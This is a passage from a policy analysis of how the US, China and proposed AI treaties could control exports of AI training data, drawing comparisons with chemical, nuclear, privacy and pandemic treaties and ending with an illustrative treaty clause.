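How strict the rule is depends on the type of deal. An American company may not sell or license covered data to a covered person. If it meets a set of cybersecurity requirements, it may hire a Chinese contractor, employ someone who lives in Russia or accept an investment from either country, even if this gives access to the data. But the rule bans these deals too when they would give a covered person access to genomes or the other molecular data in bulk. The programme has no equivalent of the deemed export. It treats almost everyone inside the United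 States as an American, so the Chinese engineer in California could normally work on the genomes.

The programme also covers resale, perhaps the hardest problem for any control on something that buyers can copy. When an American company sells covered data to a buyer in France, for example, the contract must forbid the buyer from reselling it to a country of concern or a covered person. If the company learns or suspects that the buyer has broken this term, it must tell the Justice Department within 14 days. The United States can therefore restrain French buyers without regulating them directly, but the reporting duty depends on the seller hearing about the resale.

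That clause covers the data but not what the buyer makes from it. The French company could train a medical model on the records and sell the model in China. One of the DOJ rule's examples does involve a model. A company licenses an algorithm that can reveal the personal data it was trained on, and passes it to a Chinese parent company so that the parent can extract the data. The rule treats this as evasion. The example would not match an ordinary sale of a model that only became more capable by training on the data.

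The genomes of 5,000 Americans are fifty times the programme's threshold, so the company cannot sell them to the developer in Shanghai. If the 5,000 people were French, the ban would not apply, because the programme protects only Americans. The programme also does not cover the practice environment. Dagher quotes the provision that excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", including trade secrets. The programme would therefore allow the company to sell the environment even if it cost millions to build and the company's American customers wanted to keep it from their Chinese rivals.

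### Extending the programme to training data

Dagher wants the White House to close that gap. He cites reporting that the six largest Chinese labs together spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies. Under his proposal, the president would declare a national emergency over the supply of "AI development services" to countries of concern and direct the Justice Department to add those services to the Data Security Program. The program would then ban sales to listed Chinese developers and require checks on other customers.

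The Shanghai company would then lose the practice environment if it was on the list of developers, or if it asked for one built to its specification through a front company that the vendor should have recognised. Dagher would pay people to report such sales. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president the power to declare this kind of emergency. An existing scheme pays people who report violations of the act 10 to 30% of the penalty, from a $300 million fund. Data vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom might notice what a customer had ordered.

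In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment to stop presidents from using their emergency powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news. Congress widened the amendment in 1994. In 2020 federal courts relied partly on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's measures against TikTok.

Dagher tries to avoid the amendment by restricting a service, since a vendor that builds tasks to a lab's order does more than ship a publication. American sanctions rules have long made a similar distinction, protecting informational materials only if they are complete at the time of the deal. The Data Security Program also excludes technical and functional data from the protected category, on the ground that Congress meant to protect expression.

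That argument is strong for the practice environment, which is working software with a grader attached. It is weaker for some of the other things Dagher would restrict, such as experts' written reasoning. A senior lawyer's five-page explanation of how to value a lawsuit reads much like a legal journal article, and a court might well see it as expression. A rule limited to services would also miss vendors who sell environments as standard, finished products. Extending the rule to finished products would make it more likely to breach the amendment.

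The Commerce Department could avoid the Berman Amendment by adding made-to-order data to the EAR, because those regulations now rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than IEEPA. Dagher's whistleblower payments depend on IEEPA, so they might not be available under this approach. The department would also need to add a list entry, which would raise the same difficulties over what counts as "required" and "specially designed".

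The First Amendment applies to both routes, since it protects freedom of speech from Congress as well as from the president. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over the export of encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. The government can still restrict protected speech in some cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it forbid Americans to give training and expert advice to listed foreign terrorist groups, even on peaceful subjects. A ban on writing demonstrations for a listed AI lab would similarly forbid helping a listed group, but a court would probably want strong evidence before treating a commercial chatbot company like a terrorist organisation. Dagher's exemption for public datasets makes his proposal easier to defend, since a rule against publishing data would restrict speech to everyone.

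If the United States joined a treaty, Congress could state in the law carrying it out that the Berman Amendment did not apply. Congress could not set aside the First Amendment this way. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of four Supreme Court justices rejected the idea that an international agreement could free the government from constitutional limits, and American courts have followed that view since. The treaty's clause on data would therefore have to be narrow enough to survive in American courts, and the United States, the largest data exporter among the members, might have to commit to fewer restrictions than the others could.

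### China's grades of data

China grades data by the state's interest in it. The Data Security Law of 2021 defines *core data* as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. The grade below is *important data*, which ministries and regional governments list for their own sectors and areas. The law also provides for export controls on data that belongs to a controlled item. China's separate regulation on dual-use goods likewise defines them to include "relevant technical reference and other data", in CSET's translation.

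In China, a company generally needs to pass a government security assessment before it sends important data abroad. Since 2024 it has had to treat its data as important for this purpose only if officials have told it to or have published a list that covers the data. Some free-trade zones loosen the rules further with *negative lists*, which name the data that needs clearance and let other data leave more freely. China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) describes an expansion of Shanghai's list in May 2026 that made compliance easier for foreign-invested companies. Regulators still punish breaches, and in July 2026 China Briefing reported that the travel company Ctrip had been fined 10 million yuan for illegally exporting personal data.

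If a Chinese company were selling to an American lab instead, the genomes would again be harder to sell. China's privacy law classes genetic data as sensitive, and 2023 rules on human genetic resources require a security review before anyone gives foreigners the genome sequences of more than 500 people, if the transfer could affect public health or national security. The example involves 5,000 genomes, ten times that number. Unlike the American programme, these rules apply to all foreign countries.

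The practice environment would face far fewer obstacles, since it contains no personal data and would count as important data only if officials had listed something like it. A buyer could also try to acquire the company that made it, but China has recently tightened its rules on such acquisitions. 荣 describes the case of Manus, an AI agent company that developed its product in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to undo the deal. Manus announced in August that it would stay independent.

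New outbound investment rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 1 July 2026, between the order and Manus's announcement. 荣 explains that the rules govern what companies do with their operations and shares abroad, while the export catalogue identifies the technologies the state wants to keep. China Briefing warns multinationals that the rules will also affect cross-border collaboration and data flows. A treaty clause that mentioned only sales of data would not cover deals like Meta's, in which the buyer gets the datasets, staff and customer records together.

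### China's draft catalogue

The catalogue that 荣 mentions is a list of technologies that Chinese companies may export only with a licence or not at all. It serves industrial policy as well as security. The ministries added battery manufacturing technologies in July 2025, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) takes this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

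On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. They invited comments until 15 November, according to 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The revision was apparently still a draft in early December, but companies must already register exports of the proposed technologies in advance, giving the buyer, destination, use and expected value. They must register licences and transfers of ownership, as well as deals in which a foreigner takes control of the technology's Chinese owner, as Meta tried to do with Manus.

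The annex to the draft would control the export of models based on the data they were trained on, which neither American system does. The ministries would ban the export of large models that provide services after training on China's core data, as worded in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), and would require a licence for models trained on important data. These controls would apply to a model's weights even if the data never left China. Had the American programme worked this way, the French company in the earlier example could not have sold its medical model to China.

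Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, stresses that these two controls apply to models of any size. The draft also sets thresholds for computing power and parameters, and 荣 reports a further test of whether a model ranks among the ten most capable in the world. A small model trained on restricted geological surveys could therefore need a licence even if a much larger one, trained on public web pages and outside the top ten, did not.

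The draft reportedly allows traces of protected data of up to 0.1%. Some allowance seems necessary, because a developer that trains on much of the internet cannot rule out having collected a leaked official document. But a percentage is generous. If officials counted in tokens, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens could contain 20 billion tokens of protected data, several times the text of a large online encyclopedia, while a model trained on 20 billion tokens could contain only 20 million. The largest models would get the largest allowance, although the ministries wrote these two controls to apply to models of any size.

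Officials would also have to establish what data a model was trained on, and its weights do not include a list of that data. Chinese authorities could inspect a domestic developer's records, but a treaty body would need the host government's help to do the same.

China's technology export controls don't cover large parts of the AI trade. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's spokesperson as saying that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company exports a restricted model if it installs the model on a foreign customer's servers, but not if the customer queries it over the internet or uses it through an app. Foreign labs could therefore still collect a restricted model's answers and train on them, a practice known as distillation, which American officials complain about when the customers are Chinese.

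The draft's treatment of open models is more surprising. It excludes technology that is already published, as Wassenaar and the EAR do. 荣 points out that this exclusion covers the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but not Baidu's unpublished ERNIE 5.0. The commerce ministry also promises automatic licences, granted almost on notification, to companies that release AI technology as open source. If this promise covers models trained on important data, a developer that needed an ordinary licence to sell its weights to one buyer in Canada could get an automatic licence to release them worldwide. The ministry presumably accepts this inconsistency because open models have won Chinese companies users abroad.

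The draft would add a second layer of control over the genomes. Suppose officials had designated the 5,000 records as important data. Even if the Chinese company kept every record at home, it would need a licence to export a model trained on them to predict disease, unless the exception for traces applied. It could avoid the licence by letting foreign hospitals query the model from abroad.

The practice environment is harder to classify. The draft restricts technology for agents above certain performance levels. 荣 lists some of them, such as being able to break a goal into at least 20 steps and complete 90% of them, or to choose correctly among 200 outside tools at least 90% of the time. An environment helps to teach these skills but has no success rate of its own. The company could reasonably argue that it was exporting a training environment rather than an agent. Officials might answer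 that the environment was part of the technology for producing an agent.

That gap may not last. Dagher reports that China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their key training data. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that people in the industry warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make Chinese companies less competitive abroad. American data vendors would face the same trade-off under Dagher's proposal.

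None of these systems makes a country's access to data depend on whether it has joined an AI treaty. The Data Security Program names its six countries, and the Chinese commerce ministry says its catalogue is not aimed at any particular country. But the draft does favor members of one international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The ministry promises easier exports among members when the technology is for building up their AI capabilities, sharing technology or writing common rules. Buyers in other countries would have to use the ordinary licensing process.

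## How a treaty could treat states that stay outside it

The drafters of an AI treaty have to decide how members should deal with countries that don't join. The Council of Europe's convention offers little guidance because it has no rule on data for countries outside it. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, but its signatories took on no obligations specific to general-purpose models. More useful examples are the treaties researchers have proposed and older treaties on chemicals, nuclear fuel, personal data and viruses.

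### How far AI treaty proposals reach data

The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) reworked the draft around a coalition led by the United States and China. Both versions would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24.

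A country that stayed outside the treaty would mainly lose access to chips. Under both drafts, officials would apply a *presumption of denial* to requests to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to an outside state, refusing them unless the buyer had an unusually good case. Chip sales between parties would get a presumption of approval. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to join, because members could keep making and using AI chips if they accepted monitoring.

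Neither draft forbids parties or their developers to send data to outside states, but both set rules for inspecting training data. Developers in member countries would have to give inspectors supervised access to all the training data for any run above 10^22 operations. The treaty's staff would log who looked at the data and guard against copying. In the November version, inspectors could not remove data from the training site.

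The drafts also restrict research. The *Tentative Draft* would require parties to monitor or ban research that improves the "methods used to create frontier models", which it defines to include data curation and data generation. A team looking for a better way to filter web pages, or to have models write their own training tasks, would therefore need to check with the treaty's agency. But the restriction applies to the search for new methods, so a vendor could keep producing tasks with a known method and sell them anywhere. Scher and colleagues kept the definition but no longer use it in their article on research, which covers improvements to training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence. Some work on data would presumably still be covered, but it is harder to tell which.

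The rule closest to a data ban prohibits parties from assisting banned research, for example by funding it, hosting it, teaching it or supplying controlled tools. Neither draft limits this rule to research inside member countries. Suppose a lab in an outside state is developing a banned technique for generating training tasks and orders 5,000 expert-written examples from a vendor in a member country. The sale could well count as assistance. If the lab wanted the same examples for ordinary training with familiar methods, the sale probably wouldn't count, however capable the resulting model. Whether a sale counts as assistance therefore depends on the customer's research plans, which the vendor may know little about.

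Scher and colleagues consider going further by having members stop outside states from renting chips over the internet or using AI models through online interfaces, but they don't suggest withholding data. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also set its limits in computing power.

Parties could still restrict a state's access to data as a sanction. The *Tentative Draft* would let a party sabotage or destroy any state's AI hardware as a last resort if the party had credible evidence that the state was trying to build superintelligence. Outside emergencies, the party would first have to try milder measures such as trade restrictions, which might include a data embargo. The embargo would be a response to the state's conduct, whether or not the state had joined the treaty. Other parties would not have to take part. MIRI's *Summary* (2026)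 says they need only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against development elsewhere.

Taiwan shows why even a strict treaty needs a way to make exceptions. Most governments don't recognise it as a state, so it probably couldn't become a party. The presumption of denial would then apply to sales of chip-making machines to TSMC, on which the world's supply of advanced chips depends. Scher and colleagues propose copying an arrangement from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

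When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) formally published the agreement in July, they still saw no political will to put it in place. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a less drastic plan that would make trade depend on certification. An international organisation would check whether each country had adequate AI regulations and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also limit exports of "AI inputs, models, and products" to certified countries.

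Training data is an AI input in the ordinary sense of the word, so the plan could cover it. But Trager and colleagues discuss inputs such as chips and other specialised hardware, and don't explain how officials would control the export of a dataset. The plan also addresses data through licensing. Before a large training run, developers would have to tell their national regulator what data they intended to use.

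The best idea in Trager and colleagues' plan is to require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. International sanctions often fail because each government would rather let another bear the cost of punishing an offender. Under this requirement, trade with uncertified countries would stop automatically, and governments would have to make an effort to resume it. Trager and colleagues admit that if a large market left the arrangement, others might follow.

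Similar pressure has worked in banking, at least in raising formal compliance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they note that it is hard to tell how much this reduced money laundering. They would also let the AI organisation monitor companies on behalf of small states. Without this help, some countries that have no objection to the rules would stay outside because they lack trained inspectors.

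In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would stop exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to any country not found compliant with an international agency's safety rules. A country that later complied could ask for reassessment. The agreement would cover only these chips, which make up less than 1% of high-end chips, and the most advanced equipment for making them, so it would not cover data.

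Belfield would introduce the chip agreement in stages. Governments would first give each chip a unique number and register its owner, then audit suppliers, then require security features, and finally deny chips to countries outside the scheme. A data treaty could not follow the same order, because copies of a file don't have their own serial numbers.

| Proposal | Who loses access | What they lose | How far it reaches data |
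|---|---|---|---|
| *Tentative Draft* | Outside states | AI chips and chip-making equipment | Opens members' training data to inspectors, restricts research on data methods, and bans help for prohibited research |
| Scher and colleagues | Outside states | AI chips and chip-making equipment | Same rules on inspection and help, but a less explicit restriction on data research |
| Trager and colleagues | Uncertified countries | AI inputs, models and products | "Inputs" could include data, but the examples are hardware |
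| Belfield | Countries not found compliant | The best AI chips and the equipment to make them | Does not cover data |

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in fridges and spray cans. Under the original Article 4 (UN Environment Programme, *Article 4*), parties had one year from the treaty's entry into force to stop importing the chemicals from outside states. Developing countries with a grace period on their own cuts would be barred from exporting the chemicals to outside states from 1993. Other parties could still export them, but from that year they had to count those exports against their own consumption limits. A 1990 amendment replaced these export rules with a ban for every party.

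An AI treaty could copy the milder version by capping the amount of made-to-order training data each member may export to outside states, instead of banning the exports. Such a cap would be difficult to define because data, unlike CFCs, has no uniform unit.

The parties extended the ban as they added chemicals to the protocol. The amended text that UNEP publishes has a separate paragraph for each new group of chemicals, with its own starting date. A country that has joined the protocol but not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as an outside state for that chemical. This rule would suit an AI treaty, whose list of controlled data would need frequent changes. A member that refused to control training environments, for example, could lose access to other members' environments but still receive other data.

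Article 4 also exempts an outside state from the trade ban if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the protocol's main controls and has submitted data to show this. The parties used this provision for Colombia in 1992, before it joined. Compliant outsiders could trade but could not vote on future rules, which gave them some reason to join. Every UN member eventually joined. The trade ban probably helped, along with a fund that paid many of the costs for developing countries.

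Besides the chemicals themselves, the parties to the Montreal Protocol banned imports from outside states of listed products that contained them, such as fridges and car air conditioners. They also agreed to consider a ban on products made with the chemicals but no longer containing any, such as a circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent that had since evaporated. This idea is the protocol's most relevant to AI, but also its least successful. In 1993, in Decision V/17, the parties concluded that such a ban was not feasible. Customs officers would have had little or nothing to test for.

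AI models raise the same difficulty. A model that has memorised medical records is like a fridge containing CFCs, because an inspector could, with some effort, get the records out. A model that trained on the records and only became better at diagnosis is more like the circuit board. China's draft rule on models trained on protected data would control models of this second kind. So would Trager and colleagues' ban on imports whose supply chains involve uncertified AI, which might extend to a car designed with uncertified AI software. Officials could enforce either rule only with records from the developer or manufacturer, and an outside state would have no duty to provide them.

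### Chemical weapons and end-use certificates

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and treats trade with outside states differently for each.

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemical weapons such as sarin and a few chemicals used to make them. Parties may transfer these only to other parties and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. A treaty on AI-related data could have a similar restricted list for data that would help someone build a biological weapon.

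Schedule 2 covers chemicals that are dangerous but have some commercial uses. For example, thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes but is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The convention gave companies three years to adjust. Until April 2000, they could still sell these chemicals to outside states if the recipient's government provided an *end-use certificate*. In it, the government stated the quantity, the purpose and the final user's name and address, and promised that no one would use the chemical for weapons or pass it on. After that date, parties had to stop the sales, but they exempted weak mixtures and consumer goods packaged for retail sale, such as pens.

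Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, an ingredient of many plastics. Parties can sell these to outside states with an end-use certificate. The convention required parties to consider tighter rules after five years, but they did not agree on a ban.

Israel signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it, so parties treat it as an outside state when they trade in scheduled chemicals.

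The three-year delay would be useful for data, because vendors and their customers sign contracts months ahead. End-use certificates would be less reliable than they are for chemicals. Inspectors can compare the amount of thiodiglycol an ink factory bought with the amount of ink it sold, because making ink uses up the chemical, but training does not use up a dataset. Certificates would still create a record, and a government that had signed a false certificate would find it harder to get the next shipment approved.

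### Nuclear exports and India's waiver

Nuclear trade rules mostly depend on whether the buyer accepts inspections, so they differ from a ban on trade with countries outside a treaty. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars countries with nuclear weapons from transferring them to "any recipient whatsoever", including other parties. Article III covers nuclear material and specialised equipment for civilian use. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for transfer embargoes, but parties may export these goods to countries without nuclear weapons if the nuclear material involved is under IAEA safeguards. These safeguards are accounting rules and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted the material to weapons.

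That condition left a gap, because an outside state could put an imported reactor under safeguards and run a weapons programme elsewhere. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls through guidelines that are not a treaty. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted safeguards on *all* its nuclear activities.

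An AI treaty would face the same choice. Members could sell a dataset to an outside lab on condition that inspectors can see how that lab uses it, or on condition that the lab's country opens all its large AI projects to inspection. The first condition is easier to accept, but it wouldn't let inspectors see what the country's other labs are doing. It is also weaker for data than for uranium, because a lab could show inspectors one copy and train on another.

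India never joined the NPT and kept its weapons, so the 1992 rule shut it out of most nuclear trade. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived the rule for India, after the United States campaigned for the waiver. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its pause on nuclear tests. Under the separation plan, it would put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards.

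Supporters argued that the waiver brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection than exclusion had. Critics replied that India had received one of the main benefits of the NPT without giving up its weapons, and that other countries would ask for the same. Pakistan did ask, and the group gave it no waiver. Both arguments have merit, but the procedure was hard to defend. The group had not published criteria under which any country could qualify, so the outcome depended heavily on India's importance and American diplomacy. If an AI treaty had no rule for exceptions, members would probably still make them for large outside states, and smaller states would have less chance of getting an exception.

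### Equivalence findings in privacy law

Privacy law has the most developed procedure for deciding whether an outside state's rules are good enough. The Council of Europe's Convention 108, a data protection treaty from 1981, has been in force for decades. Its modernised version, Convention 108+, dates from 2018, but in 2025 it still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force.

Under Article 14 of the new version, a party generally may not block transfers of personal data to another party for privacy reasons alone. It may do so if there is a "real and serious risk" that the transfer would help someone get around the convention, for example by passing the data on to an outside state with weak rules. Transfers to an outside state are allowed if that state's laws or binding commitments by the recipient give the data an appropriate level of protection. Some transfers are allowed without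 that protection, for example when the person concerned gives explicit consent.

The exception for evasion would be valuable in an AI treaty because members would otherwise have no lawful way to stop supplying another member that rarely checked who its buyers were.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the European Commission decides whether a country's data protections are adequate (an *adequacy decision*). The Commission examines the country's privacy law, the independence of its regulator, its courts and its government's access to data. It can approve less than a whole country. Its decision on Canada, for instance, covers only organisations subject to the country's privacy law for businesses.

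These decisions take time. Japan's came in January 2019 after about two years of talks, during which its government agreed to extra rules for data from the EU, including limits on sending it to third countries. By 2025, after 25 years of such decisions, fewer than twenty countries and territories had one. A treaty on AI-related data might require assessments of many more outside states, and training methods could change several times before those assessments were finished.

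A court can also overturn an adequacy decision. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement that thousands of companies used to send personal data to the United States, partly because American intelligence agencies had broad access to the data. The Commission negotiated a replacement, and the court struck that down in 2020. The second ruling took effect immediately, so companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers or stop them. An AI treaty could reduce this disruption by giving companies a few months' notice before an equivalence finding ended, although a buyer could use those months to stockpile data.

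A bigger problem is how to define "equivalent." Under EU privacy law, an outside state has to protect people's data about as well as the EU does. An AI treaty could require an outside state only to control re-exports, or also to regulate its own AI developers. A country with excellent export controls but no limits on AI development would meet the first requirement, and its labs could then use the parties' best training data to build models that the parties had banned. If the treaty's purpose is to slow AI development outside its membership, an equivalence finding has to depend on rules for developers, as Trager and colleagues' certification would.

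### Pathogen data and the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization's (WHO) Pandemic Agreement deals with the opposite problem of getting countries to share data. When a new virus appears, vaccine makers need samples and genetic sequences quickly. Poorer countries have often supplied these and then been unable to buy the vaccines. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 for this reason.

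The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under it, countries would share pathogen samples and genetic sequences through a common system. Participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. The Assembly left the details to an annex and asked negotiators to deliver it by May 2026. In early 2026 they still disagreed over issues including whether scientists should have to register and accept conditions before downloading sequences. The agreement can't open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

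The system would rely on contracts with manufacturers as well as duties on states, so a company in an outside state could take part. This matters because the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is home to several large vaccine makers and to GenBank, one of the main public databases of genetic sequences. An AI treaty could use contracts similarly. A lab in an outside state might receive training data if it accepted audits and safety rules, even if its government refused to join. But the government might forbid the lab to admit the auditors, so this would work best where the government was indifferent rather than hostile.

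Pathogen sharing also shows why a data ban could harm the countries that impose it. Outside states hold data that members want, including medical records, recordings of less common languages and samples of new viruses. If members withheld their data, outsiders could withhold theirs. A ban that covered data on dangerous pathogens might also conflict with the Pandemic Agreement, since a state bound by both could be required both to share a sequence and to keep it from outsiders. Drafters could avoid this conflict with an exception for public health.

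### An illustrative clause

The following clause, invented for this discussion, combines several of these ideas. It uses the term "made-to-order training data" because broader definitions would cover a lot of ordinary trade.

1. No party shall permit anyone to send made-to-order training data to a recipient in an outside state, or give that recipient access to it, without a licence. This does not apply to published data.
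2. A party may grant a licence if the recipient names the end user and the intended use, and promises not to pass the data on.
3. Anyone who receives the data from a party must obtain that party's consent before sending it to an outside state.
4. Parties shall treat an outside state as a party under this clause if two-thirds of them find that it controls the same data and regulates its AI developers to an equivalent standard.
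5. A recipient needs no licence for safety testing, public health or academic research if it reports the transfer and does not train a general-purpose model on the data.
6. Each equivalence finding lasts four years unless the parties renew or revoke it, and the parties shall review the definition of made-to-order training data every year.

Suppose Canada has joined the treaty, while Switzerland and Brazil have stayed outside it. Switzerland has an equivalence finding but Brazil does not. A vendor in Toronto builds a simulated insurance office for an AI lab in Zurich. The simulation contains 600 tasks in which a software agent has to settle claims.

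The vendor needs no licence for the sale to Zurich, because line 4 lets it treat the lab like a customer in a member state. It must still put the re-export rule from line 3 into the contract. Switzerland hasn't joined the treaty, so the lab's duties come from the contract and the Swiss laws on which the country's finding was based, not from the treaty itself.

Some months later, the lab wants to give a copy of the tasks to a company in São Paulo that is training a general-purpose agent in Portuguese. The lab needs Canada's consent under line 3 and a licence under the Swiss version of line 1. The Brazilian company names itself as the end user and promises not to share them. Officials in either country could still refuse, and probably would, because the tasks would improve a general-purpose agent. The lab couldn't avoid the rule by letting the company's engineers log in to a server in Zurich,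 because line 1 also covers access.

The lab could, however, train its own agent on the 600 tasks and sell the finished model in Brazil. Because the clause covers only data, the Brazilian company would get much of the benefit without receiving the tasks. Drafters could extend the clause to models trained on controlled data, but that would raise the problem of the circuit board. A separate rule on exporting the weights of highly capable models, whatever their training data, would be simpler.

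A university in Rio de Janeiro then asks for the same simulated office to test whether insurance agents reject valid claims from poor neighbourhoods more often. Line 5 allows this without a licence, and the university only has to report the transfer. The exemption relies heavily on trusting the university not to use the tasks for training. The vendor could lower the risk by running the tests on its own computers and sending the university only the results.

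Two years after the original sale, the Swiss parliament repeals its rules for AI developers, and the treaty's parties revoke the equivalence finding. Canadian vendors now need a licence for every new sale to Zurich. The lab keeps the 600 tasks, and the vendor can still sue if the lab breaks its promise about re-export, but Swiss officials may no longer help enforce it. By then the tasks might be too easy to teach the newest models much, but models the lab has already trained on them would keep what they learned.

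## Whether withholding data would slow AI development outside the treaty

Losing its supplier in Toronto would inconvenience the lab in Zurich, but how much it slowed the lab's work would depend on what else the lab could train on. A data ban slows outsiders only if four things are true, at least in part:

1. Developers in outside states need data that people in member states hold.
2. They cannot replace that data cheaply.
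3. Officials can see the data moving and stop it.
4. Stopping it delays AI development outside the treaty, or persuades outside states to join.

Weaknesses in the first three compound each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that vendors in member states account for 30% of a lab's yearly improvement at office work, the lab could make up half of any loss by using other sources, and controls stop 80% of sales. The lab's yearly improvement would fall by 12% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8), and it would need about seven extra weeks to make a year's progress.

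Nearly all the evidence comes from China, so it mostly applies to a treaty that includes the United States but not China. If both countries joined, as MIRI's November draft assumes, the countries outside the treaty would have much smaller AI industries. They might depend more on foreign data, but there would be less AI development to slow.

### What outside labs buy

Dagher's figure for what the six largest Chinese labs spend with American data companies, over $500 million a year, is weakly sourced. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), two entrepreneurs told Forbes that they got an estimate of about $500 million from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. That estimate covers all data labelling, with no separate amount for practice environments.

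If the six labs spent equally, each would pay American vendors about $83 million a year. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading AI lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. Although $83 million is far less than that, it would still pay for at least 40,000 tasks at the usual $200 to $2,000 each. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and a convincing copy of the office chat program Slack costs about $300,000.

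The sellers are mostly American. Dagher cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market. A ban would therefore achieve little unless the United States joined the treaty.

It is harder to tell how much the purchases improve Chinese models. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) think the American vendor Surge sells environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai. They believe these "played a huge part" in improving two models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Dagher repeats the claim but drops the words "we believe". The claim is plausible, but only the labs could test it, by training the same model with and without the purchased environments.

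The vendor Mercor has published a more direct measurement. EconoTimes reports that Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 480 separate test tasks, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or about 54 more tasks. At the usual prices, the training tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. The gain is large for that cost, but Mercor sells such tasks and had a strong incentive to publish a favourable example.

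Academic results also suggest that a small, well-chosen dataset can improve a model a great deal. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. A Google model wrote out the reasoning for each, and the researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the results. On a 30-question mathematics contest, its score rose from 8 to 15. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave 11, and training on all 59,000 gave 16. With so few contest questions, one or two points could be luck, but the 1,000 selected questions clearly produced much of the improvement that the full dataset did. The experiment also weakens the case for a ban, because the researchers got their worked answers from another company's model instead of buying demonstrations from experts.

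Chinese researchers do not describe data as their main constraint. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of China's leading labs in spring 2026, writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that a shortage of Nvidia chips was limiting everyone's progress. American buyers can also sometimes manage with less data from vendors. Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, calls data-labelling companies "not absolutely crucial" to AI developers and notes that customers have sometimes cut their spending.

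### What they could use instead

Outside labs need little data from member states for pretraining, because they can crawl the public web themselves and many already hold copies of it. Member states could withhold private archives, but an outside lab could partly compensate by making more use of the text it already has.

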